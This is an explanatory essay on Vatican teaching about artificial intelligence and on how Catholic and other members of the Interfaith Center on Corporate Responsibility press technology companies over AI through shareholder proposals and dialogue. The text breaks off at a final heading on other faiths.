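# Catholic teaching on AI and the shareholder engagement of ICCR members

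## Who are ICCR's faith-based investors, and how do they put pressure on companies?

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) is a US-based coalition of religious and secular institutional investors that use their shares to press companies to change their conduct. Catholic organizations, including orders of sisters and priests, hospital systems and asset managers, form a large part of its religious membership. The Vatican has begun in recent years to teach about artificial intelligence, most fully in Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, and ICCR's Catholic members now question technology companies about AI as shareholders. Investors call this method engagement, and it is more than fifty years old.

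### Origins in the campaign against apartheid

In 1966 the governing council of the Episcopal Church, a Protestant denomination in the United States, asked church institutions to reconsider their investments connected with South Africa and apartheid, its system of racial segregation. Five years later the church filed a shareholder proposal, a request put to a vote of all of a company's shareholders, asking General Motors to leave South Africa until apartheid ended. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, had historically kept non-financial requests off company ballots. Paul Neuhauser, a law professor and Episcopalian, used an SEC procedure to argue that this proposal belonged on the ballot, and won, according to The Living Church's *Neuhauser Honored for Half-Century of Responsible Investing*.

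The proposal drew around 3 percent of the vote, according to Pension Boards-UCC's *From South Africa to Climate Change*. Even so, the Episcopal Archives' *Socially Responsible Investing* credits the church with prompting denominations across the country to re-examine their own holdings. In the same year, the Episcopal Church and several other Protestant denominations formed the committee that became ICCR. They were worried about the Vietnam War as well as apartheid. SNAC's archival record, *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility*, traces the group back to clergy who feared that their churches were profiting from the war.

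Catholics soon joined. In February 1973 national associations of priests and sisters started a coalition to teach Catholic institutions about this kind of work, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Catholic Coalition for Responsible Investment*. Secular investors joined later, starting with the investment firm Calvert Group in 1982.

According to Church Publishing's *A History of ICCR*, which draws on ICCR's own brochure, churches and pension systems filed 185 proposals on apartheid in the summer of 1986. On October 20 General Motors announced that it was selling its South African investments, and IBM announced its withdrawal the next day. It is hard to know how much the proposals contributed to these decisions, since many of the same investors were also pressing governments for sanctions. ICCR's *For Five Decades, A Faithful Voice for Justice* claims only a part in a larger movement.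 Still, General Motors had in substance adopted a request that nearly all of its voting shareholders declined to support in 1971.

### The members

ICCR said on its website in March 2026 that it had more than 300 institutional investors as members, with over $4 trillion in managed assets. Josh Zinner, its chief executive, told Norton that more than half of them are faith-based (*Faith-based Investors and Institutional Shareholders push back on ESG*, 2025). The others include pension funds, labour unions, foundations and asset managers.

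A good part of the $4 trillion probably belongs to very large secular firms such as Schroders and Legal & General Investment Management, which ICCR's annual report, *Shareholder Action for a Better Future* (2026), lists as affiliates. ICCR's *The Benefits of Membership* explains that affiliates are organisations that want only limited involvement, so the total is not a measure of the support behind each proposal. The coalition's own office is small and took in about $3.9 million in 2025, roughly half of it from grants and under a third from members' dues. Its donors that year also included Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Ford, all companies where Catholic sisters have filed or supported proposals.

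Most of ICCR's Catholic members are congregations of sisters, such as the Adrian Dominican Sisters and the Sisters of Charity of New York. Orders of priests and brothers also belong, including the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate and the Jesuits. Health systems such as CommonSpirit Health and Trinity Health are much bigger institutions, and CommonSpirit's Laura Krausa chairs ICCR's board. The members also include asset managers, such as Christian Brothers Investment Services (CBIS), that invest for other Catholic bodies.

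Small congregations rarely have the staff to follow dozens of companies, so regional coalitions do much of that work for their members. Congregations in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey founded one such coalition, Investor Advocates for Social Justice (IASJ), in 1975 as the Tri-State Coalition for Responsible Investing. It now has about three dozen affiliates, most of them Catholic. ICCR also runs the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, which it launched in 2018. In August 2026 the Alliance had more than 150 investors with over $9 trillion in assets. It handles much of ICCR's work on technology. The Alliance works from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should find, prevent and account for the harm they are involved in.

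Religious and secular members can want the same thing from a company but have to justify it differently. Zinner told Norton that secular investors are clear that they engage because an issue affects a company's long-term value. A faith-based investor's duty to its beneficiaries includes investing according to its denomination's values, so it can say openly that a practice is wrong. Both still tend to talk to the company about risk.

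### How an engagement works

An investor must own shares in a company to file a shareholder proposal. Since the 1970s, Catholic sisters have bought the minimum required, typically about $2,000 worth, according to Global Sisters Report. Health systems and asset managers often already hold the stock.

Next, ICCR's members engage managers privately through letters, calls and meetings, usually with several investors acting together. They consult workers, local communities and campaign groups beforehand, so that they arrive with information the company may lack. Getting a meeting can take persistence. OMI JPIC's *ICCR shareholder engagement* (2026) reports that two long-serving members at a 2025 ICCR conference described phoning corporate offices every day or every week. Sister Susan Francois of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace thinks that religious identity helps once investors get a meeting.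 She told Global Sisters Report, "When a sister is in the dialogue, they listen differently."

If talks stall, members may file a proposal. One investor, the lead filer, submits it and negotiates, while others add their names as co-filers. At Ford, for instance, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace filed a proposal about the company's resistance to unions at its new battery plants, with the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary as co-filers.

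The company may then offer a commitment, and if the filers find it good enough, they withdraw the proposal before the vote. Hershey did this when the American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked it to publish voting results by class of share. A company may also try to keep the proposal off the ballot. Ford asked the SEC for permission to leave out the sisters' proposal, and the SEC agreed (the agency has since changed how it handles such requests). If the proposal is neither withdrawn nor excluded, it goes to a vote at the annual meeting, and the board normally recommends voting against it.

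ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change 2026* (2026) gives one season's outcomes across every subject its members work on. Members filed 436 proposals. Shareholders voted on 256, companies excluded 97 on their own decision, and filers withdrew 58, roughly one in eight of those filed, in return for an agreement. The 58 agreements don't include what members won through dialogue without filing a proposal, which is where ICCR believes most progress happens. ICCR measures success by the commitments companies make and tracks whether they carry them out. Outsiders cannot easily test ICCR's belief about dialogue because, as Zinner concedes, ICCR cannot announce many of those commitments publicly.

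The vote is usually advisory. "It could get 100% and the board doesn't have to do it," Francois says. Most proposals get far less. Of the twelve that IASJ tracked in the season Global Sisters Report describes, filers withdrew three after negotiations, the SEC let a company leave another off the ballot, and the remaining eight each got about 16 percent of the vote or less.

Investors still file proposals partly because the vote count shows a board how many of its own investors see a problem, and because a company that ignored a few letters may resume talks once the matter is public. The total can also understate support among other shareholders, since founders and other insiders often own a special class of shares with many votes each and generally vote with management. One proposal at Tyson Foods failed with 13 percent of the total vote, but IASJ estimates that almost 58 percent of independent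 shareholders backed it. An estimate that leaves out insiders is called a non-insider vote, and it matters a great deal at technology companies whose founders have kept control.

Shareholders can refile a proposal the following year if it wins a minimum level of support. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace led a proposal at Citigroup four years in a row, on the bank's respect for Indigenous peoples' rights in the projects it finances. It won 26 percent of the vote in the third year and 16 percent in the fourth. A board could reasonably take that drop as a sign that it no longer needs to worry. Francois still thought the fourth attempt was worthwhile, because Olivia Bisa Tirko, an Indigenous leader from the Peruvian Amazon, presented the proposal and told shareholders directly what the bank's financing did to her people. A losing vote brings attention and sometimes a negotiation, but it puts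 little pressure on a board that has decided not to respond.

### The principles of Catholic social teaching

Investors with quite different convictions can use shareholder engagement. Catholic members draw on Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of principles on social and economic life. *Mensuram Bonam* (2022), the Vatican's guidance for Catholic investors, sets out eight of these principles with questions an investor might ask.

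CBIS's *AI and the Catholic Investor's Responsibility* points out that AI systems can determine "who gets an interview". An employer might, for example, buy software that reads job applications and rejects most of them before a person sees them. The principles would apply to this case roughly as follows.

- Human dignity: every person has equal worth and is never a mere instrument, so the employer owes each applicant more than a score.
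- The common good is the set of social conditions that lets people and groups flourish, and by that measure it matters what happens to a whole labour market when most employers use the same filter.
- Solidarity, a firm commitment to the good of all, makes the applicants whom the software turns away the employer's concern as well.
- Social justice goes further than obeying the law and gives precedence to the disadvantaged; software that passed every legal test but kept rejecting people with gaps in their work history would still be open to criticism.
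- Under subsidiarity, people close to a decision should have real power over it, which here might mean a local manager who can overrule the ranking and an applicant who can contest it.
- Care for our common home brings in the electricity and water that the software's data centres use.
- The inclusion of the most vulnerable asks the employer to judge the system by how it treats those with the least power, for example disabled applicants or recent migrants.
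- Integral ecology treats human, social and environmental harm as connected, so that an investor would not weigh a cheaper hiring process without also looking at the other effects.

*Mensuram Bonam* insists that these principles form a system, not a checklist, and that each is incomplete without the others. In practice they can conflict. Letting local managers overrule the software honours subsidiarity, but it may also let back in the personal prejudice that the employer bought the software to remove. The principles also do not settle what error rate is tolerable or what a company should publish, so an investor has to work that out with other tools.

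### *Mensuram Bonam*: engage, enhance, exclude

The Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a body of scholars that advises the Vatican, published the guidance in November 2022 with a foreword by Cardinal Peter Turkson, then its chancellor. The Latin title means "a good measure" and comes from a saying of Jesus in Luke's gospel. The fifteen people who prepared the text included Father Séamus Finn, an Oblate priest who has chaired ICCR's board, so some of the advice on engagement comes from people who had long practised it.

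*Mensuram Bonam* does not bind Catholic investors, as Mifsud notes in a 2023 article of the same name. The document still calls on all Catholics involved in investing to formally adopt faith-based criteria, though it does not prescribe any one approach. Investing in line with the teaching of one's religion is called faith-consistent investing.

*Mensuram Bonam* describes engagement as using ownership to influence a company through "vote, voice and exit". Investors vote their shares, attend annual meetings and talk with managers. If neither voting nor talking has any prospect of working in the long term, the document says they should consider selling. It also advises investors to act together where they can, or to hire a specialist to engage companies for them. A shareholder in the company that makes the hiring software might ask it to test for discrimination and publish the results, support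 a proposal if it refused, and consider selling only after that.

The call to enhance concerns where investors put new money. An investor might practice impact investing, which means backing enterprises set up to meet a social need, or might choose the company with the best conduct in an industry. It may also use the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that commercial firms sell, provided it checks them against Church teaching. A company can score well on every ESG measure and still sell something the Church rejects. In the hiring software example, the investor would look for the maker whose product treats applicants best.

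Excluding a company means refusing to invest in it because of what it sells or how it operates. *Mensuram Bonam* lists 24 topics for investors to consider, from abortion and nuclear weapons to corruption and unsafe drinking water. The list does not include AI, but an AI company could come under its entries on discrimination, breaches of labour law or armaments.

The drafters also wrote that fears of lower returns "have largely been refuted". They support this large claim with only a few market comparisons and a ranking of ethical companies. Elsewhere, they accept that an investor who excludes some products may have to give up benefits such as diversification.

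Under the guidance, exclusion has no exceptions for some activities, including abortion. Some other cases are treated as grey areas, including "mixed investments", which are companies that do good in one part of their business but cause harm, directly or indirectly, in another. Investors may use their own judgement to exclude such a company, or to keep the shares and press for change, with specific thresholds for the company to meet. Most large AI companies would seem to be mixed investments.

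## What does Catholic teaching on AI ask of companies and investors?

Three Catholic documents can help shareholders decide what changes to ask of an AI company, and they differ considerably in authority. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a voluntary pledge. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a doctrinal note from two Vatican departments. Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches in his own name, and it carries the most weight. It is also the only one with instructions for investors.

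### The Rome Call

The Academy, a Vatican body that works on ethical questions in science and medicine, launched the Call on 28 February 2020. The text is a few pages long and ends with six principles of a line or so each.

- Transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable. A bank that used one to refuse a loan should be able to tell the applicant why.
- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit.
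- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: they must not create bias or act on it.
- Reliability: AI systems must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: the systems must be secure and respect the privacy of users.

The pages before the list contain more specific ideas. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and there might be a "duty of explanation", which would let a person learn the logic and purpose behind an algorithm's decision. On the Rome Call's *The Call* page, the organisers word two of the principles more strictly than the 2020 text does, requiring that AI be understandable to all and that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does.

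The Rome Call's *The First Signatories* lists five people who signed at the launch: the Academy's president, Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly III of IBM, the head of the United Nations' food agency and Italy's innovation minister. According to IBM, representatives of the Abrahamic religions came to the Vatican to sign in 2023. In *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025), Father Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan ethicist who has advised Popes Francis and Leo on AI, said the new signatories were Muslims and Jews. He said the organisers avoided the name "Vatican Call" because they wanted something people of any religion could accept.

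Cisco signed in April 2024. In July, leaders from eleven world religions, including Buddhism, Hinduism and Zoroastrianism, met in Hiroshima, where the Call gained sixteen signatories, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). (Benanti puts the number of religions at 21.) Salesforce followed on 27 October 2025. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) names Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm among the earlier signatories. It does not name Google, Amazon or Facebook, whose absence from the launch struck the Fortune editor Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*

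Nobody outside the companies appears to check whether they keep the pledge. The 2020 text has no clause on monitoring or penalties. The organisers expect signatories to comply with the principles. According to the Rome Call website, signatories should also make concrete commitments, promote the Call and report on their initiatives, but companies that report on themselves can choose what to leave out.

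Critics said from the start that a pledge like this would mainly help a company's reputation. Three days after the launch, The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) repeated a common charge of "ethics washing", meaning that companies adopt vague principles to deflect criticism and put off regulation. The six values were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's own, so signing may not have required anything new. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, made a similar point in praise of the Call, saying that its principles align with his company's "core belief" (quoted in Vatican, 2024).

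Kahn gave the more concrete example of Microsoft, which had recently won a contract to run many of the US military's computing tasks in its cloud. Neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police what customers did with its cloud services, and the Call does not specify whether they should. In AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics*, the research director of the group's think tank compared the Call with statements from more than 30 other organisations and found it one of the briefer and less explanatory. The Call sets no consequences for breaking a principle, and its definition of reliability is circular, since it defines the term as working reliably.

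The organisers reply that the critics have misunderstood the Call's purpose. Benanti told Cisco that it is "not about evaluation or compliance" and is a voluntary "offer of value". He described it to Tews as a cultural movement that will have succeeded when nobody needs it any more. Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's current president, said at the Salesforce signing that the task was to translate ethics into practice.

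This is a fair account of how a movement might spread, and a stricter text would probably have attracted fewer signatures. It also largely supports the critics' point, since the Call gives outsiders no way to tell whether signing has changed how Microsoft or Salesforce behaves. The Call is useful to investors mainly because signatories have made a public promise, and shareholders can ask what they have done about it.

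### *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published the note on 28 January 2025. Pope Francis had approved it two weeks earlier, so it is official teaching, though it ranks below an encyclical. The doctrine office has often used such notes to correct errors, but *AI and the Vatican* explains that this one had another purpose. Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of what the Pope and various Vatican offices had already said about AI. It is meant especially for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops (paragraph 5), so companies have to pick out the parts that concern them.

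The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* objects to using one word, "intelligence", for both people and machines (10). In AI, it argues, a system counts as intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it produces them (11). Human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It includes step-by-step reasoning and a direct grasp of truth (14), and it develops through a body, relationships and a personal history (18, 31). AI can therefore perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think (12), and people should see it as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (35).

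Some of these claims depend on what machines can do now, such as the claim that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment (32). No benchmark result could refute the central claim, because a footnote adds that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would remain functional in nature. For the same reason, the central claim will not persuade anyone who thinks a mind is simply the set of things it does.

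A company can take the practical consequences seriously without settling that argument. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that people who treat human and machine intelligence as equivalent may come to value human beings by the work they can perform (34). It also says that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud people is a grave ethical violation (62). This would matter to any company that sells chatbots as companions.

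The Vatican note states that only a human being can be a moral agent (39), so a company cannot blame its software. Human decision-makers must keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, with accountability at each stage (44), and users share that responsibility (46). The note addresses "developers, owners, operators, and regulators" as well as users (43). "Owners" here more likely means those who own the AI system than shareholders in a company, so the word is weak support for a duty on investors.

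The note treats concentrated power as both a moral and an economic problem. A few companies control the main applications of AI, and no single person can oversee the huge datasets behind them, so a company could manipulate the technology for its own gain or to sway public opinion (53). These companies might also keep the value that AI creates, at the expense of the businesses that use it (64).

*Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI can raise productivity and create jobs (66). It says that current approaches often do the reverse of what vendors advertise, leaving workers with fewer skills, automated surveillance and repetitive tasks (67). If employers use AI to replace workers rather than complement them, it warns, a few people may benefit while many become poorer (68). It also says that AI should assist human judgment and that technological progress should not aim to replace more and more human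 work (70). It does not say what an employer should do when replacing workers is cheaper.

*Antiqua et Nova* is firmer on weapons. It repeats Francis's call for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention (100). Such weapons make war easier to wage, which undermines the principle that it should be a last resort (99). The document also says that the "existential risk" some AI researchers fear deserves serious attention (101), but that misuse by malicious people is more pressing (102). It calls for the highest level of ethical scrutiny for any military use of AI (103).

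### *Magnifica Humanitas* on how companies build and control AI

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, which began modern Catholic social teaching. The Vatican released it ten days later. Leo XIV addresses it to Catholics, other Christians and everyone of goodwill (16). It is authoritative teaching for Catholics on moral principles. He does not claim the same certainty about the technology, and he warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date (98).

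Technology companies often describe their products as tools that people can use well or badly. Leo XIV rejects this as incomplete (104). Every technical tool reflects choices about what to measure, what to ignore, what to optimise and how to classify people. For example, hiring software that marks down applicants with gaps in their work history would count against a parent who had spent five years at home with children, even if the employer used it carefully and with good intentions. If a system treats some lives as less worthy, or shuts people out with no possibility of appeal, the fault is already in the design. An investor therefore has reason to ask how a company built its model as well as who bought it.

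He then asks for clearly defined responsibility at every stage, from those who design a system to those who rely on it for decisions (105). He defines accountability as being able to identify who must justify a decision, monitor it and, where necessary, put right the harm. This is close to *Antiqua et Nova*, but the next paragraph goes further. He writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and that societies also need robust laws and independent oversight (106). Critics had made much the same complaint about the Rome Call.

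Leo XIV also discusses "alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. He says it is important to instil values and sound judgment in these systems as far as possible (198), but writes that making AI more moral will not be enough if "that morality is determined by a few" (107). He says people outside the company must be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and test them against shared standards of social justice.

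This is a good argument about legitimacy, but it covers only part of what researchers mean by alignment. They also want to know whether a system will reliably do what anyone intends, which would remain a problem even if the whole world had voted on the values. *Antiqua et Nova* comes closer to this problem when it warns that human control may diminish as models learn more independently (45).

Leo XIV's most ambitious demand is to "disarm" AI (110), a term he applies to more than weapons. He wants to free AI from the race among companies and states to build ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets for commercial or geopolitical dominance. He also wants to end monopolistic control of the technology and open it to debate. He says that regulation alone will not disarm AI, and that disarming it does not mean rejecting technology.

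It is hard to see how one company could comply. A developer that slowed down alone might lose ground to its rivals, and its shareholders would lose money. He seems aware of this, since he looks to politics to slow things down (107). A shareholder could still ask a company to support common limits, or at least not to lobby against them.

### Jobs, contestable decisions and weapons

Leo XIV welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks, but he says that the pursuit of greater profits cannot justify systematically sacrificing jobs (152). He says companies that introduce automation or AI should also take verifiable measures to protect employment, retrain workers and involve them in the process (156). Workers should not have to bear the whole burden of adapting, and companies should count the quality and dignity of work among their indicators of success. The word "verifiable"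 gives investors a basis for asking companies for figures. Leo does not say how many job losses would be too many, or what a company should do if it cannot retrain people for work that still exists.

When data and algorithms affect credit, hiring or access to services, people must be able to understand and contest the decisions, and someone must oversee those decisions (164). This is probably the easiest demand to turn into a corporate policy. The company that rejected the parent in the hiring example would have to tell her why and give her a way to appeal. An investor could then ask how many people appealed and how often they won.

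Leo XIV says that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to an artificial system (198). He gives three criteria for judging military AI (199). The chain of responsibility must be identifiable, and it includes those who design and train the technology as well as those who fire the weapon. Speed must not be the most important consideration in an irreversible decision. The technology must not blur the difference between combatants and civilians.

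He then says that investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system reached a decision, and that lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (200). Purely formal human control would presumably not be enough, since an officer who approves each target in a few seconds is hardly making a moral judgment. The encyclical sets no minimum time or level of information, so a company and its critics could still disagree about whether a given system meets this standard.

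### What the encyclical asks of investors

Early in the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that technology takes on the characteristics of those who "devise, finance, regulate and use it" (9). He thus includes funders among the people who shape a system. He returns to them in three later passages, each about a narrower subject than a short quotation might suggest.

The first concerns the attention economy. Platforms often capture users' time by exploiting their vulnerabilities, and "those who design or finance such systems bear a moral responsibility" (170). This is a strong statement because it holds financiers responsible as well as designers. But "such systems" refers to business models that thrive on human weakness, not to AI generally. The statement would clearly cover investment in a chatbot built to keep lonely teenagers talking, but not in software that detects faults in a bridge.

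He also does not explain how much responsibility each financier has. A venture capital firm that funds a start-up makes the product possible. A pension fund that buys existing shares on the stock exchange pays another investor, not the company, but it gains a vote and profits if the model works. One could reasonably conclude that the fund is responsible mostly for how it uses that vote, but the text does not say so.

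In paragraph 179, Leo XIV writes that companies and investors "need to adopt clear criteria for preventive ethical verification (due diligence)", which means looking for harm before it happens. He asks them to prioritise protecting workers, fighting forced labour and assessing the social impact of data-driven business models. The passage is part of a discussion of new forms of slavery. Earlier, he describes poorly paid people who label data and moderate disturbing content, and children who work in dangerous conditions to extract the minerals that AI hardware needs (173).

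Leo's paragraph is mostly about supply chains, but the social impact of a business model could also include surveillance or addictive design. Companies are already expected to do much the same under the UN Guiding Principles. The demand also applies to investors, so a Catholic fund would need its own written criteria before it asked a chip maker for them. Leo leaves others to decide what those criteria should contain.

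Paragraph 209, at the end of a long passage on war, lists investors among those with responsibilities in research, alongside scientists, business owners and politicians. Leo XIV warns that people who look only at their own sector may believe their work is morally neutral and may cooperate, perhaps unknowingly, with projects that fuel violence or domination. For example, if an army used a cloud company's services to choose targets, an investor who saw the company only as a business that rents out storage and computing power would be overlooking the most important fact.

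An investor cannot trace every use of a company's AI, because a general-purpose model may have millions of users and military customers often keep their work secret. But the investor can find out whether the company tries to trace how its products are used, and what it refuses to sell.

Other passages broaden the principle but add little instruction. Every phase of economic activity, including financing, has moral consequences (162), and financial interests help to fuel wars (193). Those who make investment decisions have more power than most people to change things (212). Leo XIV doesn't tell investors in any of these passages to vote, file a proposal or sell their shares, so they still have to turn to *Mensuram Bonam* for that guidance.

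The table below turns the encyclical's main demands into questions a shareholder could ask a company. The wording is illustrative and does not come from the Vatican.

| Demand (paragraph in the encyclical) | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Examine the design as well as the use (104) | What did you optimise this system for, and which groups does it serve worst? |
| Assign responsibility at every stage (105) | Which executive answers for harm, and how do injured people get a remedy? |
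| Let others debate the values (107) | Who chose your model's values, and who outside the company can challenge them? |
| "Disarm" AI (110) | Which common limits on the AI race do you support, and what do you lobby against? |
| Protect jobs (156) | How many jobs has AI replaced here, and how many of those workers have you retrained? |
| Make decisions contestable (164) | How many people appealed against an automated decision, and how many succeeded? |
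| Keep lethal force under human control (197–200) | Do your contracts forbid customers to let your systems select and attack targets on their own? |
| Do not finance exploitation (170) | How much revenue depends on time spent by users, and how do you test for compulsive use? |
| Carry out due diligence (179) | What have you found out about the pay and conditions of your data workers and mineral suppliers? |
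| Look beyond one sector (209) | Which military, police and surveillance bodies use your products, and for what? |

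## How do ICCR members use religious teaching in their work on AI?

ICCR's religious members use their teaching mainly to decide which problems to take up and to explain themselves in public. In shareholder proposals they tend to argue from business risk and human rights standards, which investors of any belief can accept.

ICCR members raised both business risks and moral concerns about Microsoft in 2025. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, an international congregation of Catholic women, led the filing of a shareholder proposal after allegations that Microsoft's technology had aided Israeli attacks on Palestinians in Gaza. The sisters asked the board to report on how well the company prevents, identifies and addresses customers' use of its AI and cloud products to violate human rights, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. In the proposal,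 they warned of "material legal, operational, and reputational risks" to Microsoft. In a separate statement, the congregation said that "the moral issue is paramount", according to Evotek's *Microsoft Shareholders Demand Report on AI Use Amid Gaza War Allegations*.

The two arguments are compatible. Most of Microsoft's shareholders have no religious duty to consider, so the sisters had to give them another reason to vote in favour. In The National's *Gaza accusations at centre of Microsoft shareholder resolution* (2025), the sisters described years of constructive discussions with Microsoft, but said that its recent answers to the allegations "lack both specificity and detail".

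According to *The challenge of AI, the dignity and integrity of the human person* (Zellner and Devitt, 2026), about 60 other investors co-filed the proposal, and together the group held more than $80 million in shares. That was a tiny stake in a company worth more than $3 trillion. In AFSC's *Unprecedented investor action demands Microsoft answer for reported involvement in Gaza genocide*, Josh Zinner, ICCR's chief executive, said the proposal had far more co-filers than usual. The secular Racial Justice Investing Coalition also backed the effort. Because the proposal left out the sisters' theology, investors didn't have to share it to take part.

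### The response to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Zinner welcomed the encyclical in a statement ICCR published after its release. He praised its "moral clarity and analytical rigor" and highlighted what Leo XIV wrote about concentrated corporate power, income inequality, the future of work, surveillance and autonomous weapons. He added that the technology industry's influence over public policy had increasingly alarmed ICCR's members and would make it harder to set sensible limits on AI. He quoted the Pope twice at some length, even though many of the coalition's members are Protestant or secular. He did not announce a campaign, name a company or mention shareholder returns.

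Father Séamus Finn, who helped prepare *Mensuram Bonam*, and Sister Susan Francois argued in MIT Technology Review on 29 May 2026 that people can still steer AI towards the common good despite a lack of regulation. They also argued that the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ratifies work investors had already begun. ICCR lists their article as *How the Pope's Magnifica Humanitas offers a template*, and it also appeared in Italian as Finn's *In che modo la «Magnifica Humanitas» del Papa offre un modello* (2026).

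CBIS, the Catholic asset manager, began pressing companies about children's safety online in 2017. Faith-based investors have questioned Alphabet, Google's parent company, about the risks of AI-driven advertising since 2021, according to Zellner and Devitt. Also in 2021, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary led a proposal on human rights at Microsoft. By 2024 ICCR was also drawing attention to algorithmic management, the use of software to assign workers tasks and monitor their speed.

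ICCR members give both religious and financial reasons for their work on AI. CBIS's *Impact & Justice Quarterly Review* (2026) traces the firm's work to about a decade ago, when Pope Francis challenged investors to hold technology and telecommunications companies accountable for harm on their platforms. But the headline of the item ICCR listed on algorithmic management cited $8 billion in staff turnover costs and a 45 percent injury rate at Amazon. According to ICCR, members who had filed proposals at Amazon for several years said they would continue because the issues "present material risks".

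Investors with no evident religious motive also asked about AI. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital filed proposals on AI and misinformation at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for Big Tech to report on human rights risks*. Open MIC, a non-profit that works with investors on technology, cited risks to the company's operations and finances as well as to public welfare when it announced that the Microsoft proposal was back. Much of this work would probably have happened without Vatican teaching.

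"Ratifies" fairly describes the encyclical's passages on exploitative design and the treatment of workers. It fits Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI less well, since none of these early campaigns asked a developer to stop competing to build more powerful models. The Vatican and the investors also did not reach their views independently, because Finn had worked with both.

### How CBIS turns teaching into policy

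CBIS assigns three internal groups to apply Church teaching: an Impact & Justice Steering Committee, a Charisms Council and a Catholic Responsible Investments team. (A charism is the particular spirit and mission of a religious order.) CBIS describes their role only in general terms, as helping to turn moral principles into investment practice. The results are easier to see in the firm's investment exclusions and its requests to the companies whose shares it holds.

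The firm excludes companies that make nuclear weapons, certain other large weapons, assault weapons and small arms for civilian customers, or key components for small arms. It lists no exclusion for AI, but it cites Leo XIV on lethal decisions and calls autonomous weapons and AI-enabled warfare a "grave moral frontier". The existing rules might well cover a manufacturer of armed drones, but would not clearly cover a company that sells software for choosing targets.

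CBIS therefore relies on engagement with most AI companies. It filed resolutions on child safety at Verizon, AT&T and Apple, and later joined others at Meta and Alphabet. As AI spread, CBIS widened its questions. It wants Catholic investors to ask how companies use AI to hire people, assign their tasks, monitor their performance or replace them, and how they govern the technology. CBIS also takes part in a wider investor coalition on ethical AI run by the World Benchmarking Alliance.

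CBIS created and leads ICCR's Child Safety and Technology Working Group, which had about 35 member organizations in May 2026. Child safety suits an interfaith group because hardly anyone disputes the moral principle, so the discussion can move quickly to what a company should do. CBIS says its engagements helped produce stronger detection tools, more safety features in messaging and limits on how strangers can contact minors on some platforms. Parents and lawmakers were pressing for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much the investors contributed.

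CBIS has also helped write the teaching it applies. It guided the working group that revised the US bishops' investment guidelines in 2021, according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) in *U.S. Bishops Approve Updated Socially Responsible Investment Guidelines*. The bishops revised them again on 18 November 2026, by 217 votes to none with one abstention, this time addressing AI. The conference follows the guidelines when it invests and shares them with dioceses and religious communities for voluntary use, according to Christian (2026) in *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto*.

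Archbishop Shelton Fabre, who presented the text, told the bishops that it drew on several documents, including *Mensuram Bonam* and the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which had been issued within the previous six months. According to InfoVaticana's *Los obispos de EE. UU. actualizan sus directrices de inversión* (2026), Fabre called shareholder action an important strategy and said that selling shares is sometimes appropriate too. The article's summary of his presentation mentions shareholder pressure over abortion, euthanasia and assisted suicide, but gives no example involving AI.

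### Little sign of the Rome Call or *Antiqua et Nova*

Members seem to have hardly used the two earlier Vatican documents in their proposals. A web search for each document found no ICCR member's proposal that cites it, and none that holds Microsoft or IBM to its Rome Call pledge. Members may have raised the pledge in private letters or meetings, which outsiders would rarely hear about.

Microsoft signed the Call five years before the sisters' 2025 proposal, but the sisters based their request on human rights due diligence. IBM would have been another natural target, because the company says it publicly reaffirmed its commitment to the Call in July 2024 (IBM, 2024). It did receive a proposal on AI bias, which the Call covers under impartiality. But PRI's *Report on AI bias at International Business Machines (IBM) Corporation* shows that the filer was partly worried that efforts to avoid unequal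 results between groups would make the models less accurate.

The closest link comes from Zellner and Devitt of FaithInvest, a British charity that helps religious groups invest according to their beliefs. They discuss the Rome Call and *Antiqua et Nova*, then urge investors to ask their asset managers how they voted on the sisters' proposal at Microsoft and another at Alphabet. But the filers themselves do not appear to have connected their proposals to these documents.

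The omission is understandable because the UN Guiding Principles give investors a much more detailed standard, which secular shareholders already recognise. A company could also answer a question about the Rome Call by saying that it supports transparency and reliability, without giving any new information. Still, members have missed an easy chance to ask Microsoft and IBM for one product decision that each company changed because it had signed the Rome Call.

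### What other faiths draw on

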